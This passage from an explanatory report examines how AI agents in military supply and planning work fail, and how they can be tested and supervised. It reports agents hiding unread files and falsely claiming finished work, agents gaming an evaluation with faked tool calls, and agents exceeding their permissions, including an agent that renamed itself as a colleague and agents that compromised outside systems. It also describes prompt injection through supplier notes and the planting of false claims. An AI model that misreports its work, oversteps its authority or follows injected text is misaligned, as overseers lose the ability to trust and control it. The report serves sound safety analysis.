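Here β is the probability that one agent's output leads an agent that reads it to adopt the claim in a given round, δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim, and ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the agents' network, measures how densely they feed text to each other. If three agents all read one another's output, ρ is 2. For decentralised groups, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, so with three such agents βρ would be 0.74, about 30 times δ. In the fitted model, the claim eventually reached 98% of agents in decentralised groups, 92% in layered groups and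 all agents in groups organised around a central agent.

Errors don't always grow, however. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) passed answers along chains of three agents, each of which refined the previous one's text. The score for unsupported or incorrect claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. The two results may differ because they involve different kinds of error. A later agent can correct a false statement about the world if it knows the correct fact. It can't know how many filters are in a depot unless it queries the depot itself, so supply errors are probably closer to the planted claims.

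When an orchestrator, or main agent, directs subagents, the orchestrator is often the main source of errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors in the final reports of three such research systems and found that the orchestrator introduced 52.6%, 84.7% and 100% of them. Many were wrong citations, like a supply summary that credits a stock figure to the wrong depot. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that its Opus 5 model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

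Answers that are correct separately can also fail in combination. In the hypothetical planning case from Richard and colleagues, the subagents for supply, strikes and intelligence collection each produce a valid plan, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. The fault arises only when the orchestrator merges them. Human staffs used to catch some of these conflicts by talking to each other, and the orchestrator replaces those conversations.

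### Reports of work that never happened

In step 39 the agent tells the supply officer what it has done. If it checked only two of the three depots but reports checking all three, the officer has little reason to look further. Smyth and colleagues compared agents' reports with records of the files the agents had opened, and counted how many planted defects were missing from each group of reports.

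| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. Overall, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misled readers, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. The share was at least 59% for every model, and more capable models in the same family did no better. In another 1,200 runs, requiring agents to use subagents led them to open more files. But 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete concealed the gap, depending on the model.

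An agent can also claim to have changed a record that it never changed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs in which agents handled simulated customer requests. In one, the agent told an airline customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database contained no refund. Agents falsely reported success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. These false reports occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail runs.

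False reports accompanied only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. Advani thinks independent checking may suppress false reports, but cautions that one environment with such checks can't establish the cause. If it does suppress them, having the depot confirm every order it receives would protect the supply officer better than a more detailed summary from the agent.

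Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause, because a developer's grading system may reward a convincing summary whether or not the agent did the work, and may give a lower score to an honest admission of a gap. They didn't test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to similar graders.

The control loop can also produce a false answer. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the main agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Commercial filters might react more often to military text about ammunition or targets, but nobody has published measurements of this.

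False reports are especially harmful when another agent continues the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a later agent may have no other account of what happened. In the cases it describes, false claims appeared next to genuine edits and checks. An officer who verified two true statements in such a report could easily trust a third that was false.

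### Actions outside the authorization boundary

An agent can make all of these mistakes while acting within its permissions. It can also cross its authorization boundary, the limit of what it is permitted to read, change or send. In the truck task, the agent needs approval before step 40. It would cross the boundary if it released the orders itself because a depot was about to close, or if it cancelled another unit's reservation to free a part, even if every truck got what it needed.

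Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, which let it rename accounts. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", although nothing in its task allowed this. It then sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

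A hypothetical case from Richard and colleagues shows the same gap between what software allows and what a commander has authorised. An agent that manages forces proposes two unit transfers, and the software treats both as ordinary reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins.

In 2026, agents at AI companies crossed such boundaries and reached real outside systems. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in July, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment, compromised outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved.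 Smyth and colleagues, citing METR's investigation, say that the agents were trying to game the evaluation's scoring and that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Anthropic disclosed failures in its own evaluations involving cyber capabilities the same month.

OpenAI has also disclosed that its systems interacted inappropriately with US and Australian government websites. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions an experimental model that accessed an Australian health system's database. On September 20, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI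 then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

A week later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was a different model from the one in the September incident. In internal tests, Astra sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and communication with users.

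The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. According to Digital Trends, Jain said it is still difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. The persistence that helps a military agent find a rare part may also lead it to try a system it should leave alone. Buyers who compare agents only by the number of tasks they finish would tend to favour those that ignore limits.

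The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though the institute ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. In some runs, Astra continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. It sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and did it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or because nobody had specifically forbidden it.

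The 29.2% figure comes from tests in which the institute gave the model cybersecurity tasks and the means to attack, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so it should not be read as the chance that a logistics agent will misbehave. The institute acknowledged that the model may also have behaved differently because it suspected that the exercise was a simulation. A supply agent that can only query stock and draft orders has far fewer ways to do damage. Army Cyber Command's agents, one of which looks for ways into adversaries' networks, are much closer to these tests than the Defense Logistics Agency's are.

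A logistics deployment could turn out worse in other respects. A supply agent has a valid login to real systems, so it can exceed its authority without breaking into anything. The institute put the limits of the task in writing, but a sergeant may only ask an agent to "sort out the parts". If a supply office took two and a half hours to stop an agent, as OpenAI did, a depot might already have shipped the goods.

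### Instructions hidden in data

An adversary can try to cause some of these failures through prompt injection, placing text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose a supplier's delivery note includes an instruction to double every open order. A clerk would find this odd and phone the supplier, but an agent may double the orders.

The weakness comes from the control loop, which combines the officer's request, the stock figures and the supplier's note into one long text for the model to read. Database programmers had a similar problem when hostile users typed commands into web forms, and they largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no separate channel for commands. Developers can label the parts of the text and train the model to give some of them priority, but this training doesn't guarantee that the model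 will respect the labels. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) calls this problem control–data ambiguity.

Menon and colleagues showed that agents can fail to prioritise the system prompt over later messages even without an attacker. They instructed agents to maximise profit in the system prompt, which is supposed to have priority, and then to minimise emissions in an ordinary message. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did not.

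Ordinary input checks don't help much. Software can check that a delivery date is a date and that a quantity is a positive number, but a free-text field can contain any sentence. Richard and colleagues note that text can pass every check of format, type and range and still change what an agent does.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

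Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk, because an adversary can try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 139 tries against the best model, and after 8 against the worst. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and defenders may notice the early ones. In the competition, some strategies also worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several families of models. A text that manipulates one office's agent may therefore work on another office's agent, even one that uses a different company's model.

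Newer models have replaced many of those in the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, says that the security company Gray Swan has kept running such competitions, most recently in August 2026. The organisers match the scenarios to tasks that current models can do, and participants try to cause harm such as leaks of private data, destroyed files and unintended payments, which would be much like unwanted supply orders.

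Supplier messages are vulnerable because many outsiders write them. Instead of breaking into the Defense Logistics Agency, an adversary can break into a small company that sends the agency delivery notes. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DLA CIO*, the agency's chief information officer says that securing small suppliers and protecting the data that feeds its AI are priorities. He mentions multifactor authentication, which makes it harder for an outsider to log in as a supplier but doesn't stop a real supplier from forwarding, unread, a message that contains hostile text.

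Analysts collect open-source intelligence from public material such as news sites and social media. It is even more exposed because anyone can publish such material. An adversary can guess what an agent will search for and put a page where the agent is likely to find it. A closed military network gives little protection if staff or software copy public text into it.

An injected instruction can also outlast the session if the agent saves it to persistent memory. It may then redirect the agent weeks later, when nobody connects the behaviour with the original message. *HARP* (2026) measured how local failures spread through groups of agents. Attacks on the agents' shared context succeeded most often, while attacks that persisted over time or in memory had the largest malicious impact.

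### False data

An adversary can also give the agent false information, such as a false stock figure, a fake photograph of a bridge or a made-up report of a convoy. A filter that looks for hidden commands won't catch these because they contain no instructions. The agent may follow its orders perfectly and still reach the conclusion the adversary wants.

Deception fools people too, but agents may be easier to mislead in some ways. Xie and colleagues found that an attacker could make a false consensus much more likely by planting a few false claims at well-connected agents. The agents that repeat a claim may then look like separate sources. A commander who hears the same thing from the supply, intelligence and planning subagents could reasonably take this as confirmation, even though all three got it from one social media post.

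True facts can make a false claim more convincing. Liu and Zhao gave models conclusions that the evidence didn't support, surrounded by plausible facts on the same subject. The models accepted 65% to 88% of these conclusions. When irrelevant facts replaced the plausible ones, acceptance fell to between 0% and 10%. The experiment didn't involve an adversary, but a competent one would presumably do something similar. It could let an agent find real photographs of a unit and a real fuel purchase, and add only the false claim that the unit is moving north.

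Agents could also notice lies that people miss, because they can compare far more reports. This works only if an honest source contradicts the lie and the agent acts on the contradiction. Agents seldom acted on contradictions in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

### Sensitive conclusions from permitted records

An agent can cause harm even when its records are accurate, its permissions are correct and no adversary has tampered with its inputs. In a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, an AI system combines separately protected records into a list of units that will struggle over the next 60 days.

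The truck task does the same thing on a small scale. Suppose the battalion has 60 trucks. The mileage log and service schedule show that 12 of them will need a new brake part by day 14. The stock record shows that the unit has none, and the delivery table shows that the earliest shipment arrives on day 23. Each record reveals little alone, but together they show that the battalion will be without a fifth of its trucks from day 14 to day 23, which would be much more useful to an enemy than the whole mileage log.

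Access controls have trouble with the conclusions an agent draws because they usually apply to existing records. The supply system can check whether an agent may read a stock figure, but it can't check a conclusion in the same way because the conclusion doesn't exist until the agent writes it. The agent may then save it to its notes or send it in a message, and either may have weaker protection than the original records. According to MeriTalk, Lee told an audience in November that organisations must protect "insights we don't even know our data could reveal".

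Human analysts have always been able to combine records in this way, but it took time, and few people had access to every source. An agent with broad access can do it in minutes for anyone allowed to ask. A user who can't get a list of weak units might still piece one together by asking about tyres one day and fuel pumps the next. An outsider could also use prompt injection to request the finished assessment without having access to the records.

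An approved program may gain this ability without anyone at the organisation deciding to allow it. Brandon Dixon of the security company Ent described a hospitality firm whose employees uploaded sensitive personnel records through WhatsApp after the app had added Meta's AI. The firm had approved WhatsApp but not its AI. The same thing could happen in a military office if a supplier adds an agent to logistics software the office already uses.

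Dixon's company, like Lee's, sells security products, and neither gave figures on how often this happens. The risk is still credible because the mechanism is simple. It is also hard to avoid, because the supply officer needs this combined answer to keep the trucks running.

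## What can testing show before an agent is put to use?

Before a unit relies on the truck-parts agent, testers can run it on old supply records and count its mistakes. That count applies only to the agent and records they tested. The supply officer needs the agent to work on next month's records, and by then it may have new notes in its memory, access to another database or a different model. Most of the difficulty in testing agents comes from this difference between the system tested and the system in use.

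### An assurance case for the truck agent

Engineers use an assurance case to set out their reasons for trusting a system. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects them. For the truck agent, the claim could be that in fewer than 1% of runs, it fails to list a part that will run short within 30 days.

Testers could use records from past months, for which it is now known which parts ran out, and give the agent only what the records contained at the time. Suppose it handles 299 such cases without omitting a part. Anyone arguing that the result will hold for future requests would then need to show that the old records contain the same kinds of errors as the current ones, that the officer asks for much the same things as the testers did, and that the model, tools and instructions haven't changed.

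Any of these could be false. If a clerk had cleared the outdated document numbers before the testers copied the records, no test case would include an order from 2017 that will never arrive. The agent could then pass all 299 cases and still miss the sixth part in its first week. A reviewer who only checked that the claim and the evidence were on file would still approve it.

Richard and colleagues think the main danger with agents is that test results can satisfy a procedure without supporting any conclusion about the system in the field. They also separate the test from the decision to use the agent. An authority outside the test organisation usually makes that decision, and it also considers need, cost and schedule. A commander might reasonably accept an agent that omits a part in 3% of runs if the clerks omit one in 5% of theirs.

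### Eight assumptions behind military tests

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, to find out what military testers assume. They extracted 240 practices, counting a practice only if they could tell from the document what testers examine, when, and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They drew eight assumptions from the practices, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. The depot examples in the table are invented.

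| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | An order for spare stock and an order that strips a depot bare look like the same class |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | The agent picks its own sources, and text from them can act as an instruction |
| Specifiability | The connected systems stay the same | Someone adds a fourth depot's database or a new subagent after the test |
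| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | An early difference affects every later step, and notes carry over between runs |
| Stability | Results hold until someone declares a change | New memories alter behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | The agent divides the goal into parts and may reorder them |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents send each other free text that nobody can specify beforehand |
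| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and intervene in time | The agent works quickly and changes, so the person's understanding goes out of date |

An agent's freedom to pick sources also makes test results hard to explain. Suppose testers delay one depot's data in half of the runs to learn whether late reports lead to more errors. If the agent reacts by consulting an older stock list, the delayed runs differ from the others in two ways. The testers would need further runs to learn whether the delay or the old list caused any extra errors.

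Models that seem safe when tested separately can be unsafe when combined. In a study that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3% of the time when attacking them separately, but 43% of the time when combining them. The attacker combined the models deliberately, so the 43% figure isn't an estimate for a military planning system. Testing the whole system is also difficult because results vary between runs. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than this normal variation.

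The eight assumptions hold better for some agents than for others. A truck agent with a fixed list of tools, no subagents and a memory wiped after each task would nearly meet several of them. A unit can therefore make an agent easier to test by giving up features, although for some jobs, such as handing a picture of the sea from one watch to the next, memory is the reason to use an agent. The argument against assuming that an agent's goal stays fixed may also be weaker than it looks, since newer models rarely drifted on their own in Menon and colleagues' experiment.

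### Claims that testing could still support

Richard and colleagues argue that the documented methods don't adequately support a broad claim such as "the planning agent is reliable", and they derive ten narrower claims. They don't conclude that testing agents is futile, and they think four kinds of claim could be recovered if the methods for testing them mature.

Testing can show that an agent is fit for a stated role under stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, list the weather, road types and speeds for which they designed a car, then test a sample of situations from that list. A similar list for the truck agent might specify one battalion, three depots and the current record format. War makes such a list harder to write, because an enemy will look for conditions that aren't on it.

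Testers could also provide evidence that they can recognise an unsafe sequence of actions even when the agent's final answer looks fine. A related claim is that separate software checks the most consequential actions against written rules before they take effect. Testers can verify this for a precise rule, such as "no release without approval", but a goal like "keep the trucks running" is too vague to verify.

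The remaining claim is that testers know how much the agent normally varies between runs well enough to notice an unusual change. They can measure this variation by repeating tasks with the same model, tools, settings and starting memory.

Finding out why behaviour changed is harder. Testers can record every tool result in a run and feed the same results to the agent again, or alter one saved note and leave everything else the same. With a team of agents, they can insert a known error into one agent's message and trace it through the other agents. Many of these methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command and control.

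Some evidence can only come from actual use. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the agent from when it passed its tests, and periodically give that copy a sample of the work done by the agent in use. If their answers begin to differ, a likely cause is the notes that the agent in use has gathered. Under this approach, approval would have an expiry date and somebody responsible for renewing it.

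The study has important limits. Richard and colleagues used only public documents, so classified programs may already have solved some of these problems, and experienced testers may do useful things that no document describes. They ran no experiments and inferred most of the weaknesses by comparing the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods. The study is therefore a good guide to where an argument could fail, but it does not measure how often this happens.

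Human supervision is the biggest gap. The researchers list it among the eight assumptions but don't assess how to restore it, because that requires experiments with people, which the documents they collected didn't cover. They warn that until criteria for supervision exist, promises of human oversight are based on an operator being present rather than on evidence that the operator is supervising the agent.

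### How many runs are enough?

If an agent fails in a share p of its runs, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough successful runs in a row to bring this probability down to 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in less than 1% of runs, testers need 299 runs without a failure. For a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. Dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same numbers, so ruling out a disaster that happens once in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 runs. No unit will test a supply agent that many times, which is a strong reason to have other software block the worst actions.

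A test of 299 runs with no failures allowed is also hard on good agents.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 299 runs |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% standard, would still fail this test about a quarter of the time. Testers can plan to allow one failure, but then they need 473 runs to support the same claim.

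Developers also can't keep testing new versions until one passes. If a developer submitted 20 versions that each failed in 1% of runs, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got through 299 runs without a failure. After each fix, the count should restart on cases that the developer hasn't seen.

The formula applies only to independent runs. Suppose testers run the agent ten times on each of 30 past cases, and it succeeds all 300 times. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given case, the repeats add nothing, and the testers have 30 independent results, which rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. Agents vary from run to run on some tasks but not on others, so the 300 runs count as somewhere between 30 and 300 independent results.

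Memory creates a worse problem, because runs are no longer independent if the agent keeps its notes. Run 200 may depend on something the agent wrote in run 12, so a single note could cause 50 failures or happen to prevent them. Testers can make the runs independent by wiping the memory before each one, but then they are testing an agent without the memory it will have in use. To properly test an agent with a month of notes, they would need 299 separate months of notes, one for each run.

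Test results go out of date when the agent's tools or model change. If the Defense Logistics Agency changes the format of its stock query, or the company behind the model replaces it, the 299 runs were done on a system that no longer exists. The old results may still be a reasonable first guess about the new system, but how good a guess would also need testing. A quick recheck of 30 cases has the same weakness as before, because the failure rate could be 9% even if all 30 succeed.

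A single office can't solve this by counting failures during normal work. At one request per working day, or 250 a year, 299 runs take more than a year and 2,995 take about 12 years. The model would probably change long before the count was complete. Offices that used the same agent on similar records could pool their results, which is a reason to prefer a few common agents to 100,000 homemade ones.

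### Grading the whole trajectory

A test that counts only wrong final answers as failures will miss others. Suppose the truck agent releases an order in step 33 without approval, notices its mistake, cancels the order and finishes the task as planned. The supply officer receives the same five drafts and summary as in a run without the mistake. A test that grades only the final answer would give both runs the same full score, although in real use the depot might have shipped the part before the cancellation.

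An agent can also pass such a test by luck. For example, an agent that never queried one of the three depots would still recommend the right transfers if that depot happened to be empty.

Testers can't simply compare each run with one model trajectory, because there are many acceptable ways to do the job. The agent may query the depots in any order, for instance. They can instead write rules that every acceptable trajectory has to satisfy. For the truck agent, the rules might look like this:

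| Rule | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|
| The officer's approval comes before any release | A program that reads the log |
| The agent queries every depot for every short part | A program that counts the queries |
| Every stock figure in the summary matches a query result | A program that compares the two |
| The agent investigates any open order more than a year old | A program, if the investigation uses a known tool |
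| The agent has a sensible reason for preferring one depot | A supply expert or a language model |

The second rule would catch the skipped depot, and the fourth would catch the order from 2017. Programs can apply most of these rules quickly. At half a minute per step, a person would need about 100 hours to read the nearly 12,000 steps in 299 runs of 40 steps. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance.

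For questions that no simple program can answer, testers can use another language model as a judge, which reads the agent's trajectory and applies written criteria. Richard and colleagues report mixed results. On software tasks, judges that could look for evidence themselves were nearly as reliable as human graders. But in the first benchmark with expert-labelled agent trajectories, no judge did well on every kind of task. Rewording the criteria without changing their meaning also changed some verdicts.

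Model judges can also give too much weight to an agent's stated reasoning. When experimenters rewrote that reasoning but left the agent's actions unchanged, the judges' false-positive rates rose by as much as 90%. Testers could limit this by showing the judge only the log of tool calls and results, though the judge would then have less information about why the agent acted. Richard and colleagues recommend using model judges to explore results and choose which runs to examine more closely, but not to certify a system.

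### Military benchmarks

Military tests for language models range from exam questions to simulated wars. *SALUTE* (2026) tests knowledge of doctrine and defence news. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models know the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on what a commander should do in battles based on real conflicts since 1945. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) has models analyse a crisis from a packet of staff documents. In Drinkall (2025), models run imaginary countries through a crisis.

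| Benchmark | Size | Models tested | Main result | Several steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SALUTE* | Eight kinds of question | Small general models and one adapted to defence | The adapted model beat two versions of Qwen3-8B on all eight | No |
| Johns and colleagues | 519 prompts | 21 commercial models | "Critical gaps" in following military rules | No |
| Li and colleagues | 136 scenarios | Nine | Legal compliance from 31% to 92% | No, one decision per scenario |
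| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 10 scenarios, 1,257 requirements | 20 | Best model got 62% of items right | One long answer |
| Drinkall | 90 simulations | Three | Strikes on civilian targets in 16.7% to 66.7% of runs, depending on the model | Yes, 14 turns |

The MA-Bench study is the most useful of these for staff work. It tests mission analysis, the first step in planning, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a course of action. For each fictional packet of ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory, the models had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked each brief against requirements written by planning experts. Models met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine facts, and 33% when they had to infer something that no document stated.

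At least 60% of the missed requirements were plain omissions. For example, one packet named seven partner governments in a table. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners". A commander would find nothing false in that brief but would not know which governments to contact.

The models were also weak at looking ahead. They met 72% of requirements about the limits on an operation, which the documents usually state, but only 31% of those about what the commander would still need to know before deciding. Giving the models more computing for reasoning made little consistent difference. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of the mistakes that the experts had listed, about three per brief, but ranked fifth on coverage. A buyer who sees only an overall score can't tell whether a model earned it by making few mistakes or by covering more of the requirements.

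It is unclear how bad a score of 62% is, because no human planners wrote briefs for comparison. A planning team takes a week or more to write one. Experts also disagree about what counts as good enough. Four planners graded the same 190 items and split evenly on 26 of them.

The count of mistakes is less reliable than the count of omissions. A language model did the grading, and in a sample of 22 verdicts on the most serious mistakes, it found the mistake in 45% of cases, while most of the planners found it in 9%. Confusing wording may explain part of this difference, and the researchers corrected 13 items before the main test. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which was part of the Thunderforge team, but the low scores do not make automated planning look good.

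The study also found that the content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off nine of the model's ten briefs on two of the crises in mid-sentence, without a refusal message. A headquarters that had tested the model only on the other eight crises would not have discovered this problem.

The legal results from Li and colleagues varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the constrained decisions, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied in 31%. When the researchers compressed the small model to save memory, its compliance fell to 7.5%. A unit that expects to lose its network might want a compressed model like this one, but it would learn very little about that model by testing the uncompressed version.

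How often a model refused was a poor guide to its legal judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with the law less often. The commercial models also refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, even though those scenarios involved similar violence.

These compliance figures need some caution because three of the nine language models under test also did the scoring, using checklists from military lawyers. Majority voting limits the effect, but it can't remove a bias that the judges share. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues dealt with this problem better by comparing judges from three companies, and found that none favoured its own family of models by much.

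Drinkall comes closest to testing work over many steps. Six imaginary countries, all run by the same model, chose up to three actions each turn, and a summary of the results shaped the next turn. Llama 3.1 struck a civilian target in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. The region of the crisis made little difference.

The set-up may have encouraged violence. Drinkall acknowledges that half of the 30 available actions were strikes. Every country ran on the same model, so the model was reacting to copies of itself, which could make escalation more or less likely than against a different opponent. This study also had no human baseline. Choosing from a list of 30 actions is much simpler than finding a part, because the agent can't pick the wrong database or misread a document number.

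None of these five tests required a model to search a supply system or change a record in one, so the results are better evidence of a model's knowledge and judgment than of an agent's reliability. Testers could extend the MA-Bench method to agents, since its graders look only at the finished brief. They could put the same documents in a database, let an agent find them, and measure how much worse its brief is than one written with the documents supplied.

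### The Pentagon's guidance and its test office

When the Pentagon launched Agent Network, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and use. CDAO had already released guidance in April 2024 on testing AI that forms part of a larger system. Richard and colleagues cite that guidance on behaviour that appears only in the whole system and can't be traced to one component, so the Pentagon's test experts knew about this problem two years before the launch. The researchers also cite a 2025 document from the department's research and engineering office when they say that methods for monitoring a system's data are more mature than methods for monitoring an agent's behaviour.

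Guidance also needs people to apply it. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major weapons, and CBS News reports that by law no weapon system can go into full production without the office's approval. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 (82 civilians and 12 military personnel) to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader), according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). CBS News puts the original number of civilians at 118.

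Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) quotes him as saying that this work affected the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter". He expected to save $300 million a year.

Most of the saving must come from contractors, since dividing it among the 48 staff who were cut would give more than $6 million per person. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that the order also removed most of the office's 100 to 200 contract staff, and that much of the office's spending had gone to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation. The saving is about four-fifths of the office's running cost, which CBS News put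 at $377 million. The office could ask for some of the money back after a 60-day adjustment period.

Critics replied that the harm from the cut would outweigh the savings. Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that a smaller office can oversee fewer programs, and that the military will waste money on faulty weapons and send troops into combat with badly tested equipment. In a June letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren told Hegseth that the decision would lead to service members' deaths and urged him to reverse it (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). She pointed out that the office exists because the armed services had failed to test their own weapons adequately. By October, she and Representative Donald Norcross were calling the reduction "dangerous" and warning that it put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg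 Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

The critics' point about independence applies especially to agents, because nearly all the published figures on military agents come from the organisations that build or promote them. The critics' prediction about lives is hard to verify, and Hegseth may be right that some of the work was redundant.

The cut probably matters little for an agent that a clerk builds in an afternoon with Agent Designer, because an office that reviews major weapons would be unlikely to look at it anyway. The cut matters more for a large project such as Agent Network, if this office carries out the promised operational evaluation. Such an office would also have to retest agents more often than most equipment, because a new model or a changed tool can require another test even after an agent has passed.

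## Can people supervise agents in practice?

In the invented truck-parts task, a supply officer reads five draft orders and a summary before the agent releases anything. To supervise the agent, the officer needs accurate information about what it did, the knowledge to judge it, the authority to stop it, and enough time to act before the orders take effect. An officer who lacks one of these can still approve the orders, and the record will look the same as if the officer had all four.

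### What a supervisor needs

The agent's own summary may be inaccurate. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents that had left files unread usually hid this in their reports. The officer could read the log of tool calls instead, but a 40-step log takes 20 minutes at half a minute per step, and the mistake in step 9 looks like an ordinary lookup.

An officer who has the log open still has to know what to look for. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, at each decision point the approver has to judge the agent's choice as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended results, and follow a plan of many steps across scattered sources. They also have to remember the agent's goal, its current state and what it has already done. The paper argues that current interfaces are not designed to support this work. The approver's knowledge may also fade, so a clerk who has approved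 drafts for two years without writing any may no longer notice that a document number from 2017 is odd.

A clerk who spots a wrong order may have the authority to stop the agent but no way to do so if another office runs it. People with full control can also be slow to act. In September, OpenAI took more than two hours to stop a training run after an alert.

| | Picture of what it did | Knowledge to judge it | Authority to stop it | Time |
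|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The screen shows a situation that has already changed | No pause in which to ask a specialist | The order to stop arrives after the release | Minutes, where a clerk took a day |
| Volume | The officer reads summaries because there are too many logs | One person judges drafts from several specialties | A stop also holds up all the correct orders, so people hesitate | Less for each draft |
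| Long trajectories | The mistake lies dozens of steps back | The officer has to recall what the agent knew at each point | A stop leaves half-finished work that somebody has to sort out | A longer log to read |
| Subagents | The main agent passes on a sentence and drops the database row behind it | Each subagent may need a different expert | A stop may not reach subagents already at work | Several trajectories run at once |

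Richard and colleagues argue that delegation between agents raises the pace and scale of activity, so a failure sooner affects the picture that commanders use. They also point out that introducing an agent changes who decides what and who talks to whom. A team's performance can therefore change without any change to the software.

### Do people reject wrong advice?

A good supervisor has to avoid two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led the supervisor to reject it, and algorithm aversion is rejecting output that the supervisor should have accepted.

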